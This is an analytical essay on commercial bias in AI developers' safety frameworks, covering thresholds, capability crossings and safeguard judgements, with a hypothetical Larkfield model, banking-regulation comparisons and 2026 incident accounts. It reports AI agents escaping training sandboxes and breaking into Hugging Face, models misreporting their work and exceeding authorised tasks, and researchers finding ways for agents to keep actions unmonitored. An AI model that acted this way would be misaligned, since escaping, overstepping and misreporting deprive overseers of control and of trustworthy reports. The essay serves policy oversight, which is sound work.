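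Stelling and colleagues also found that companies tend to commit to "developing" mitigations instead of specifying them in advance. A company can keep a promise to develop a filter by building a weak one. For the danger that people lose control of a model, the frameworks typically list open research questions. Stelling and colleagues accept that this vagueness may be pragmatic, because nobody can specify a defence that hasn't been invented. But it leaves outsiders with nothing to assess until the company announces that its safeguards are ready, which is also when it most wants to release the model.

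A numerical limit doesn't remove a company's discretion. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ruled in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. The numerical limit still let outsiders spot the discrepancy immediately, which they couldn't have done if xAI had promised only "acceptable" honesty.

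A reviewer should also ask which document sets the standard that safeguards must meet. Just before Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's main policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. A regulator who confirmed that Anthropic had followed this framework would have learned little about whether the safeguards were enough.

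### What a 99% filter stops

Larkfield improves its filter until it stops 99% of dangerous requests in testing. If one person makes 50 attempts, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is

> 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. With 500 attempts it is more than 99%.

The 99% is also only an estimate. If Larkfield tested 500 requests and five got through, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%, so the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds would be between about 15% and 70%.

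Account bans lower a person's chance of getting an answer more than a slightly better filter would. If Larkfield bans an account after its third blocked request, a person with one account has about a 3% chance of getting an answer, and would need about 17 accounts to get back to 39%. The value of a ban therefore depends on how well the company checks who is opening accounts, which a test of the filter doesn't measure.

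It also matters whether the company links one person's attempts. A dangerous project needs many answers. If it needs 20, and each takes about 100 attempts, the person will make about 2,000 requests and the filter will block about 1,980 of them. A company that looks at each request separately will count those 1,980 blocks as successes. If it links them, it can see that one person keeps seeking the same kind of help, and step in long before the twentieth answer.

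Some harmful projects consist of requests that each look harmless, so the filter doesn't block them and the blocking rate doesn't account for them. For this reason, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, ai.rud.is reports. Anthropic says it caught several real attacks, in which someone used a compromised account against the customer's own systems, only by looking across many requests. But some customers have arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data, and ai.rud.is expects trouble when heavily regulated ones have to give that up. Anthropic could therefore lose customers by strengthening this safeguard.

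The attempts may not be independent either. Perhaps the filter always stops 99 kinds of dangerous request and always misses the hundredth. Most people would never get through, however often they tried, but someone who happened on the hundredth kind would get an answer every time. Larkfield would report 99% whether or not the attempts were independent.

The rate also leaves out the harmless requests that the filter blocks by mistake. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. In a million requests it stops 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, or roughly 50 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Larkfield's sales staff will hear from the honest customers it turns away every day, so there will be constant pressure to loosen the filter. A small change to its settings after the release would attract far less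 attention than the launch did, so a reviewer should ask for both the launch-day settings and the current ones.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it applied its safeguards for High cyber capability as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them, complained that the release lacked safeguards against misalignment. The group reads a High cybersecurity rating as requiring these too. A filter doesn't provide them, because it protects against malicious customers.

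Gallagher, who sets out the complaint, cites two passages in the system card. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards", and on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. Gallagher reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only when a model also shows long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without supervision. OpenAI did not claim to have shown that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, because it says it has no robust way to test for it. Both thezvi and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

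OpenAI's reading makes some engineering sense. A model that loses track of its task after a few hours can do less harm on its own than one that can work for weeks, and protections against it may be less valuable. OpenAI itself also disclosed the problem, though deep inside the document.

But on this reading the requirement depends on an ability that OpenAI cannot measure, so it might never take effect. The reading also makes uncertainty about autonomy a reason to leave safeguards off, although OpenAI treated uncertainty about the cyber threshold as a reason to apply them in the same release. If OpenAI had applied the "cannot rule out" rule to both, it would have had to add the misalignment safeguards or produce evidence that the model lacked autonomy.

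Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The breach involved different models, so it doesn't prove that releasing GPT-5.3-Codex was unsafe, but it suggests that the missing category of safeguard is more than a technicality.

As Gallagher points out, no independent body could settle the dispute before the release, and OpenAI had written the rule and was its only interpreter. The Midas Project also has a position, since it argues for binding standards. An outsider can learn more from how the rewritten Preparedness Framework treats the point than from either side's motives. If OpenAI believes its reading, it can state the autonomy condition openly and attach a test to it, whereas dropping the condition would concede the complaint.

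### Eleven months without the biological filter

A safeguard can also work as tested but cover less than the company believes. Anthropic disclosed such a case in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, its automated filters for blocking dangerous biology requests did not run on any traffic from the outside firms whose workers talk to its models and rate the answers. According to ai.rud.is, about 50,000 people, vetted only by those firms, had roughly 133 million exchanges without the filters.

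The setting that turned off the filter also turned off the record of what it would have flagged, so reviewers received no alerts. A dashboard that counted flagged requests would have shown nothing wrong on this route.

After finding the gap, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 as a classifier to search the transcripts it still had. The search flagged 62 transcripts that did not come from Anthropic's own testers, and the company found no concerning misuse in them. It also argued that serious help with a biological weapon would take sustained interaction over weeks, not a handful of exchanges.

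The search is decent evidence, though it can reveal only what the classifier recognises in the remaining transcripts. The argument about sustained interaction is weaker here. Each person averaged about 2,660 exchanges, or some 240 a month, so many of them had the weeks a serious project would take. Most were presumably doing the ordinary rating work the vendors paid for, which is a better reason to think little happened.

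The gap raises the residual risk, but the filter's blocking rate does not reflect it. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests but runs on only 90% of the traffic, it stops about 89% of them overall, and someone using an uncovered route faces no filter. Laboratory tests of the filter would not have found Anthropic's gap, because the filter itself worked. An auditor can check coverage by listing every route by which anyone can reach the model, including those used by contractors, staff and partner companies, and sending down each one a harmless test request that the filter should block and log. The check needs no expertise in biology and could run every week.

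To its credit, Anthropic published the failure when it could have fixed the setting and said nothing. It also retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no more than "low". But until the disclosure, readers of its safety documents had no way to learn of the gap, which Anthropic itself had missed.

### The price of monitoring and Astra's limited release

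OpenAI's monitoring had a larger gap when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, because it did not cover the model that escaped. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI chose its safeguards based on the capabilities it thought the model had, so underestimating the model also led it to choose inadequate safeguards.

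The monitoring that OpenAI then introduced uses classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one). The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert a person within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

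Press accounts differ on what the 20% overhead is measured against. Constantin describes it as a fifth of the machine. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the system adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute that OpenAI monitors, meaning the computing power its models use to produce output. If monitored inference made up a third of OpenAI's computing, the monitoring would add less than 7% to the total. A company that cites the 20% figure as a reason to monitor less should also have to state the overhead as a share of its total computing.

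Interruptions cost more than monitoring. For two weeks, OpenAI paused training its latest models for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing a run uses, a two-week pause wastes about as much computing as ten weeks of monitoring would use. A company that weighed the costs properly might therefore have started monitoring before July. But the extra 20% is certain and falls on a project this month, while a breach is only possible, and each project leader can reasonably hope it will happen to someone else.

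OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the records of the July attack. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident whose course it already knew. The test indicates that the system would catch a repeat of that attack, but it is much weaker evidence that the system would catch one that unfolds differently.

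OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's cyber capabilities. Axios reported on 1 September that the company would give the full capabilities only to a small group of testers, and OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. According to the listing in OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, the company's overview of Astra's safety also describes stronger protections against misuse and misalignment, more monitoring, and remaining challenges. Anthropic similarly offers one set of weights with two levels of filtering. Customers get Fable 5, which has broader filters, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, is available only by invitation.

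Restricting access reduces the residual risk by limiting how many people can try to misuse a model, so it depends on controlling who gets in. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that gave them access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out, and no weights or customer data leaked, but it took most of those two weeks to find out.

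A limited release also postpones part of the safeguard judgement. OpenAI has to judge the safeguards again each time it gives another group access to Astra's full abilities. An expansion usually comes without a system card or much press coverage. A board could ask for a written safeguard judgement at every expansion, not only at launch.

### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI has since tried to make its reasoning about safeguards more formal by using safety cases, a method from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). In its September guidelines, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

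The guidelines contain more checks on the company's own staff than the Preparedness Framework does. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the main ones:

- Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond to it.
- The senior leaders who review the case include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
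- The leaders of a training run answer for its safety case and for their handling of incidents, and this counts in their performance reviews.
- Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it.
- If a new problem could invalidate a case, OpenAI starts a plan to pause all the training that relies on it.

The veto is a real change from the 2025 framework, which lets "OpenAI Leadership" approve a release against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. Under the guidelines, one unconvinced reviewer can stop a run. But the reviewers all work for a company that wants the run to go ahead, so they may all be lenient. The dissent report helps because it leaves a written objection that an auditor or a court can later compare with what happened.

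The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, though, not the use of models inside the company or by customers (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). The release of a model therefore still depends on whether OpenAI thinks its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

An incident on 20 September, eight days before OpenAI published the guidelines, is a useful test of them. A model in training got through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically, as OpenAI had expected it to, that staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI had announced its 30-minute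 rule a month earlier. This monitoring would have passed a review that only counted layers, and it did detect the escape quickly, but the handover from the monitor to a person with the authority to stop the run failed.

The guidelines require an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. In September somebody did acknowledge the alert, so that rule alone might not have stopped the run. In November OpenAI responded with Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, though a person or monitor still has to decide to stop the job. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case, and that Control Room refuses all requests if it breaks down. The system therefore enforces this requirement, and an auditor could check that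 by trying to start a job without a safety case.

In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI also explains how its protections change as a model passes safety reviews on the way from research to release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies more on isolating and monitoring the model, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. As access widens, it relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls built into the products. This ordering is sensible, but it means the evidence about the model's behaviour has to be strongest at the last stage, which also brings in most of the revenue. There is some sign that the reviews can stop a product, since OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on tests of deception.

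California's attorney general takes a much harsher view, alleging in a lawsuit filed in November that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested these allegations. If the case goes far enough, though, OpenAI may have to hand over internal records of how it judged its safeguards. Outsiders have otherwise seen such records only by invitation.

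### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case

Anthropic did invite METR to review its reasoning about misalignment, and METR did so in October. Anthropic's August report sets out that reasoning in a detailed argument about models that misbehave in high-stakes settings. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) considers this argument more formal than the report's treatment of weapons or automated research. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

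Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought its reasoning probably still supported "very low". It did so mainly because of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July. The institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models that had internet access and reduced safeguards. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 harmful actions against real targets, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic hadn't yet seen the transcripts when it wrote the report.

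Both the company and its reviewer accepted the verdict of "low", but neither relied fully on the written argument. This is more reassuring about the verdict than about the method, which Anthropic will presumably use again for the next model.

The monitoring figures in the same report give a reason for doubt. Anthropic checks all of some kinds of internal traffic but only 0.2% of one large category, and ai.rud.is reports that the incidents behind the higher rating all happened in that category. If each of Mythos 5's 17 actions had appeared in a separate request, a 0.2% sample of requests would have had about a 3% chance of including any of them. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March also found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed only some of them.

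METR's earlier work for Anthropic suggests that a reviewer in this kind of case needs both its own measurements and confidential material from the company. For its March review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used both, along with preliminary results from tests it had not published. Without its own measurements, a reviewer can judge whether the argument is consistent but has to trust the company's numbers. For monitoring, the most useful numbers are the share of each kind of traffic that the company checks and the time from an alert to a stopped job. A company could publish both without showing anyone how to get past the safeguards.

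## Which judgement is most exposed to commercial bias

An auditor with a month to check a release cannot examine all three judgements with equal care. The time is best spent where commercial pressure could most easily have changed the developer's answer without outsiders noticing. Five criteria help to find that place:

- Room for discretion is the range of answers the company could defend on the same evidence.
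- Visibility is how much of the company's reasoning outsiders can see.
- Money at stake is what the company would lose at that moment by giving the strict answer.
- Time to discovery is how long a lenient error can last before someone notices it.
- Ease of reversal is how cheaply the company can correct the error. If a correction would be expensive, the company has a reason not to look for errors.

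| | Threshold placement | Crossing determination | Safeguard judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room for discretion | Wide: the company chooses the harm, wording, baseline and consequence | Moderate: test scores limit it | Wide: there is usually no published pass mark |
| Visibility | High: old and new texts are public | Partial: outsiders see results but rarely test logs | Low: publishing every gap would help attackers |
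| Money at stake | Usually small, because the model does not exist yet | Large, because the model is nearly ready to sell | Large, and no later judgement can rescue the launch |
| Time to discovery | Often years, until a model comes close | Weeks or months, once customers push the model further | Days for a public trick, months for a hidden gap, perhaps never for misuse that nobody traces |
| Ease of reversal | Easy on paper, costly once products depend on it | Fairly easy while the company runs the model on its own servers | Technically easy, but customers resist stricter filters |

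### The case for each judgement

A lenient threshold can make honest work on the other two judgements useless, because careful testers will correctly report that a dangerous model is below the threshold and nobody will have to examine the safeguards. Gallagher objects that companies write the standards by which they judge themselves. She also quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety frameworks once these became inconvenient. They reasoned that the investors and computing providers who pay for training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns.

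Small changes in wording can change whether a threshold has been crossed. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described its threshold for AI-accelerated research as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the overall pace in version 3.1 and said the change did not significantly alter the substance. The choice is defensible, but under the other reading, based on Kwa's estimate of individual productivity, the company might well have crossed the threshold by the summer. Outsiders could spot the ambiguity because the text was public, and anyone can still compare the two versions.

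The best evidence of pressure on judging whether a model has crossed a threshold comes from inside a developer. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and later led Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. In a forum post giving his own views, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he explains how the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had reached the next level for biological weapons or AI research would have required protections against state-backed attackers, and he saw no way to build these in time without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years. The declaration could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he thought it would do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare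 that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky's account deserves weight because companies seldom admit such pressure. But it also supports a change he had been pushing for, since the case for replacing the old policy is stronger if that policy harmed judgement. GovAI adds that a company with an incentive not to declare a crossing could mislead the public about the risk.

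A developer can also avoid a crossing determination by deciding that a model is not new. In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. According to Gallagher, Google first told her group that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had conducted further safety evaluations. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, but Google has not confirmed this in the exchanges she describes.

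Such an omission can happen without anyone falsifying a result. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Operators and officials followed formal procedures while serious safety problems persisted.

A company judges its safeguards after it has spent the development money, and often when it has a launch date. The standard it applies can also be unclear. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's staff disagreed about what its ASL-3 security standard required. Some believed it required defences that would stop sophisticated technical employees with authorised access from stealing the model's weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others believed it did not, and he thinks Anthropic probably met this lower bar even without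 the limits on outgoing data that became its main security project. The same defences could therefore pass or fail depending on which reading the company adopted.

The judgement also continues after launch. Karnofsky describes staff ruling on paying customers' requests for exemptions from the filters. He says Anthropic's published report on its ASL-3 safeguards gave staff a reason to refuse, because people often objected that the company would have to explain a change in the next update. A developer that publishes less would lack that restraint.

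### What happens when an outsider controls one judgement

Suppose Heron is unsafe. There is a 10% chance that Larkfield has placed the threshold too leniently, a 20% chance that it misjudges the crossing in its own favour, and a 30% chance that it accepts weak safeguards. Any one of these errors is enough to release the model. If they are independent, the chance of a wrong release is

> 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.496

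or about 50%. An outside body that made one of the judgements perfectly would reduce this chance.

| What outsiders control | Chance that Heron passes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Threshold placement | 44% |
| Crossing determination | 37% |
| Safeguard judgement | 28% |
| Crossing determination, while the safeguard error rises to 45% | 50% |

The bottom row allows for Larkfield's reaction. Suppose a regulator takes over the crossing determination and correctly finds that Heron is over the threshold. Larkfield can then keep its launch date only if it finds the safeguards sufficient. If this extra pressure raises the chance of a lenient safeguard judgement from 30% to 45%, Heron's total chance of passing is 1 − (0.9 × 0.55), or about 50%, which is about the same as before the regulator took over.

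The benefit of controlling the safeguard judgement is harder to cancel in this example. Larkfield's chance of a lenient crossing determination would have to rise from 20% to 44% to cancel it. Controlling the safeguard judgement also helps most if the errors are not independent. Suppose the same optimistic people cause all the errors, so Larkfield makes the rarer ones only where it also makes the more common ones. Heron then passes 30% of the time, and only control of the safeguard judgement lowers that rate, which falls to 20%.

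These results depend on invented probabilities. If the chance of error were 30% for the crossing determination and 20% for the safeguards judgement, outside control of the crossing determination would bring the larger benefit. The example shows that it matters which error is most common and that leniency can shift from one judgement to another, but it cannot show which error that is.

### How banks responded to a fixed rule

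Bank regulators have tried setting a rule while leaving the measurement to the banks. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that the owners absorb losses first. Under the Basel I agreement of 1988, regulators set the same capital requirement for every loan in a broad category, and critics objected that a bank could earn more by choosing the riskiest loans within a category. Under Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default. Regulators wrote the formula that converted the estimate into a capital requirement, so a lower estimate saved the bank money.

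*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tests whether financial incentives affected banks' estimates. Of the 1,603 German banks in its sample, 45 adopted the new approach, and each moved its loans over one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved its models. For several years, such a bank estimated default probabilities for all these loans, but only some of the estimates affected how much capital it had to hold. A company that borrowed from two banks might be under the new approach at one and still under the old one at the other, so the paper compares estimates for the same company in the same year.

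The estimates were 22 to 29% lower where they determined the bank's capital, which meant 12.5 to 17.5% less capital for a typical loan. Actual losses on those loans were similar or higher. Interest rates were also similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk when they priced the loans. If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the required capital would have been €34.7 billion higher, an increase of 76%. The understatement was larger at banks that were short of capital, and the mismatch between capital and losses was larger where the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs.

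The gap came largely from new loans that banks made after the reform. When an existing loan moved to the new approach, the bank's estimate for that borrower did not change significantly, so banks do not seem to have lowered their existing estimates. An auditor who looked only for altered estimates would have missed most of the effect. Behn and colleagues say that their paper is not about outright fraud, and compare the pattern to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

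*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the biggest US banks' own estimates of default risk, which they had to report to regulators, on large loans that several banks shared. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks sharing a loan should have reported roughly the same probability of default because the borrower was the same, but one bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median for its shared loans, and another's averaged 69% above.

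Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, even when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time. A permanently bolder attitude to risk is therefore an unlikely explanation. Incompetence would be more likely to cause scattered errors than errors in one direction. The estimates from banks with little capital also matched their loan prices less well, as if the banks had left out information they used elsewhere. The pattern was stronger for privately held borrowers, about whom outsiders know less. Plosser and Santos compared the banks with one another, not with later defaults, so they could not tell which estimates were accurate.

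Behn and colleagues found the worst understatement among safe borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found more bias among risky ones. Both explain their result by the shape of the capital formula. Because the same incentive can explain either pattern, the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from either study alone, though the two measured bias differently. Both studies later appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

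The banks' behaviour fits the mechanism in Larkfield's case, because leniency appeared in the part of the process that regulators had left to the banks, but it does not confirm the size of the shift. The studies also resemble a case where the regulator sets Larkfield's threshold and Larkfield judges the crossing, whereas in the example the regulator controls the crossing and the leniency moves to the safeguards. The researchers did not measure how much risky lending under Basel I had fallen, so they did not directly observe leniency moving from one place to another.

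The comparison fails in other ways too:

- Banks make thousands of estimates, and defaults eventually show which were too low. A developer makes a few judgements a year about events that have mostly never happened.
- A bank saves a little money with every small reduction in its estimate. Larkfield gains from a lenient score only if Heron is close to the threshold, and gains nothing if the model is far below it.
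- Several banks assess the same borrower, but normally only one company assesses its own model. METR's review of Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a rare exception.
- German supervisors had approved each bank's models and required annual checks. Frontier developers face no such approval, so their bias could be larger.

A later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), favours simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which requires a certain amount of capital whatever the estimated risk. Larkfield's equivalent would be to give every new model the strict safeguards whatever its test score. Larkfield would then gain nothing by judging crossings leniently, but its judgement of the safeguards would be as exposed to commercial bias as before.

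### Strict decisions and warnings that sell

Commercial interest does not seem to push every judgement towards release. On 28 September 2026, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model misreported what it had done in some internal tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

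This was a strict decision at the final stage, on a product OpenAI had intended for ChatGPT and its coding service. It is weaker evidence against commercial bias than it looks, because an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product. Customers would have suffered first and complained to OpenAI. They would not notice a filter that occasionally lets through help with making a pathogen, so OpenAI would not have had the same commercial reason to fix it.

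The cost of withholding the model was also limited. OpenAI had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range the week before, and a spokesperson said more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* (2026). In the quoted statement, Jain called the company's bar for releases "extremely high" but gave no figure. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the model fell short, or whether its successor will have to meet the same standard.

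The training pause is harder to dismiss, because it affected work on OpenAI's future products. After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, resumed on 1 October and later published its findings, including the embarrassing ones.

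OpenAI's decision to restart was itself a safeguard judgement. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that OpenAI stopped, but much less confident that it was right to restart.

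OpenAI's August pause also came after an escape, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The two pauses show that a developer will accept a delay after an incident, which is easier than accepting one because a test suggests an incident might happen. Pauses of two weeks and 11 days do not refute Karnofsky's statement in February that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of a safety framework.

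Warnings about danger may also help to sell the product. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction can advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, observed in June that both companies had called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public, all within the same fortnight. Experts interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought such warnings could win the companies political influence and appeal to investors.

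Timing alone cannot show that the companies are insincere. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for years. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to delay its share sale at about the time its chief executive called for caution. A company that issued warnings only to attract investors would have little reason to do that. But OpenAI's spokesperson also cited the training pause as evidence of the company's care. A costly precaution can therefore earn a company some goodwill, so an auditor should not treat the whole cost of a pause as proof of good faith.

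The promotional motive applies unequally to the three judgements. Declaring a crossing can help or hurt a company commercially, as in Anthropic's case. A company that admits its safeguards are too weak tells customers and investors that it cannot yet sell what it has built. It may gain some reputation for caution, but the immediate commercial effect is much more consistently bad than that of declaring a crossing.

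### A ranking, and what would change it

For a developer whose models have already reached important thresholds, the safeguard judgement is the most exposed to commercial bias, followed by the crossing determination and then threshold placement. The safeguard judgement combines wide discretion with little visibility when the most money is at stake, and commercial pressure on it nearly always favours leniency. The crossing determination is under similar time pressure, but test scores limit the company's discretion, customers and rival testers can soon challenge the result, and the company sometimes benefits from the strict answer. Companies have as much freedom in setting thresholds as in judging safeguards, but they set thresholds publicly and usually before a particular product depends on them.

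The top two judgements swap places where a crossing would stop development, as a Critical rating can under OpenAI's 2025 framework. Karnofsky's account suggests that the crossing determination is then the most exposed, because finding that a threshold has been crossed can delay the company by months. Anthropic removed that kind of consequence in February 2026 and declared a threshold met in November. Karnofsky had expected honesty to become easier once the consequences were lighter, and the declaration is consistent with that, although Anthropic's models had also improved greatly in between. Under the lighter rule, the company has to argue that the risks are acceptable, so the remaining pressure falls on that argument.

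Threshold placement also ranks higher if the company revises a threshold after seeing a model's scores, because it then has as much money at stake as at the crossing, and wider discretion. Placement does not rank first in every case, even though one bad threshold affects every later model. In Larkfield's case, a 10% chance of a bad threshold would mean an expected 0.5 wrong releases over five unsafe models, compared with 1.5 for a 30% chance of a safeguard error on each model. A bad threshold would, however, lead to all five wrong releases. Outsiders would also have more time to find a lasting error.

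The ranking rests mainly on opportunity and incentive, because nobody has measured how often each judgement is too lenient. On the small record that exists, METR broadly agreed with Anthropic's ratings of the risk from both automated research and misalignment, which does not reveal a difference between the judgements. The evidence that would change the order is fairly specific:

- Placement would move to the top if dated internal records showed that developers regularly loosened thresholds after they had seen a new model's scores.
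- The crossing determination would do so if outside reviewers with the same evidence often found crossings that developers had denied, while mostly agreeing with them about safeguards.
- The safeguard judgement would drop if developers published a pass mark before testing and an outside team measured the result before release.

OpenAI's rewritten Preparedness Framework may be a partial test. If the company drops the halt, its staff should find it easier to declare a Critical rating, and an auditor should expect more of the commercial pressure to affect the judgement that the safeguards are sufficient.

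## Choosing an outside check for each judgement

Even an honest and competent outside reviewer can fail to constrain a developer. They may see the evidence only after the release, when it is too late to change the decision, or see it earlier but have no power to do more than object. The design of an outside check therefore has to specify who carries it out, what they can see, when they act, and what happens if they disagree with the company.

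The three judgements need different outside checks. The right threshold depends on how much risk the public will accept. Judging whether a model has crossed it is mostly a matter of measurement. Whether the safeguards are enough depends on attackers, who keep trying after release.

| | Threshold placement | Crossing determination | Safeguard judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A legislature or regulator, after public consultation | A measurement body with its own tests | Hired attackers before release, auditors and a regulator afterwards |
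| What they need to see | Old and new texts, and the dates of model scores | The model without its refusals, test logs, unreleased models | The live system, its settings and its alert records |
| When they act | Before any model comes close | Before release, and before heavy use inside the company | Before release, and for as long as the model is on sale |
| Power they need | To set the threshold and refuse a loosening | To publish a dissent that triggers stricter safeguards | To order a repair, a restriction or a withdrawal |

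### Thresholds and public rule-making

Larkfield's scientists can estimate how many more novices would succeed with Heron's help, but they have no special standing to decide how many is too many, because most of the people an attack would harm are not Larkfield's customers. In public rule-making, an authority publishes a draft threshold, takes comments from anyone, answers them and issues a final version. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and a consultation lets companies comment while the authority makes the final decision.

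Critics doubt that a regulator can do this. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the reasoning of scholars who would rather license private organisations to set the technical standards. They argue that agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies do, and that rules written in advance cannot keep pace with the technology. The second argument is hard to dismiss. A California agency has until January 2028, almost sixteen months after the governor signed the law, to write criteria for deciding who may verify AI systems. OpenAI's models went from possibly High to definitely Critical in cybersecurity in less than seven months.

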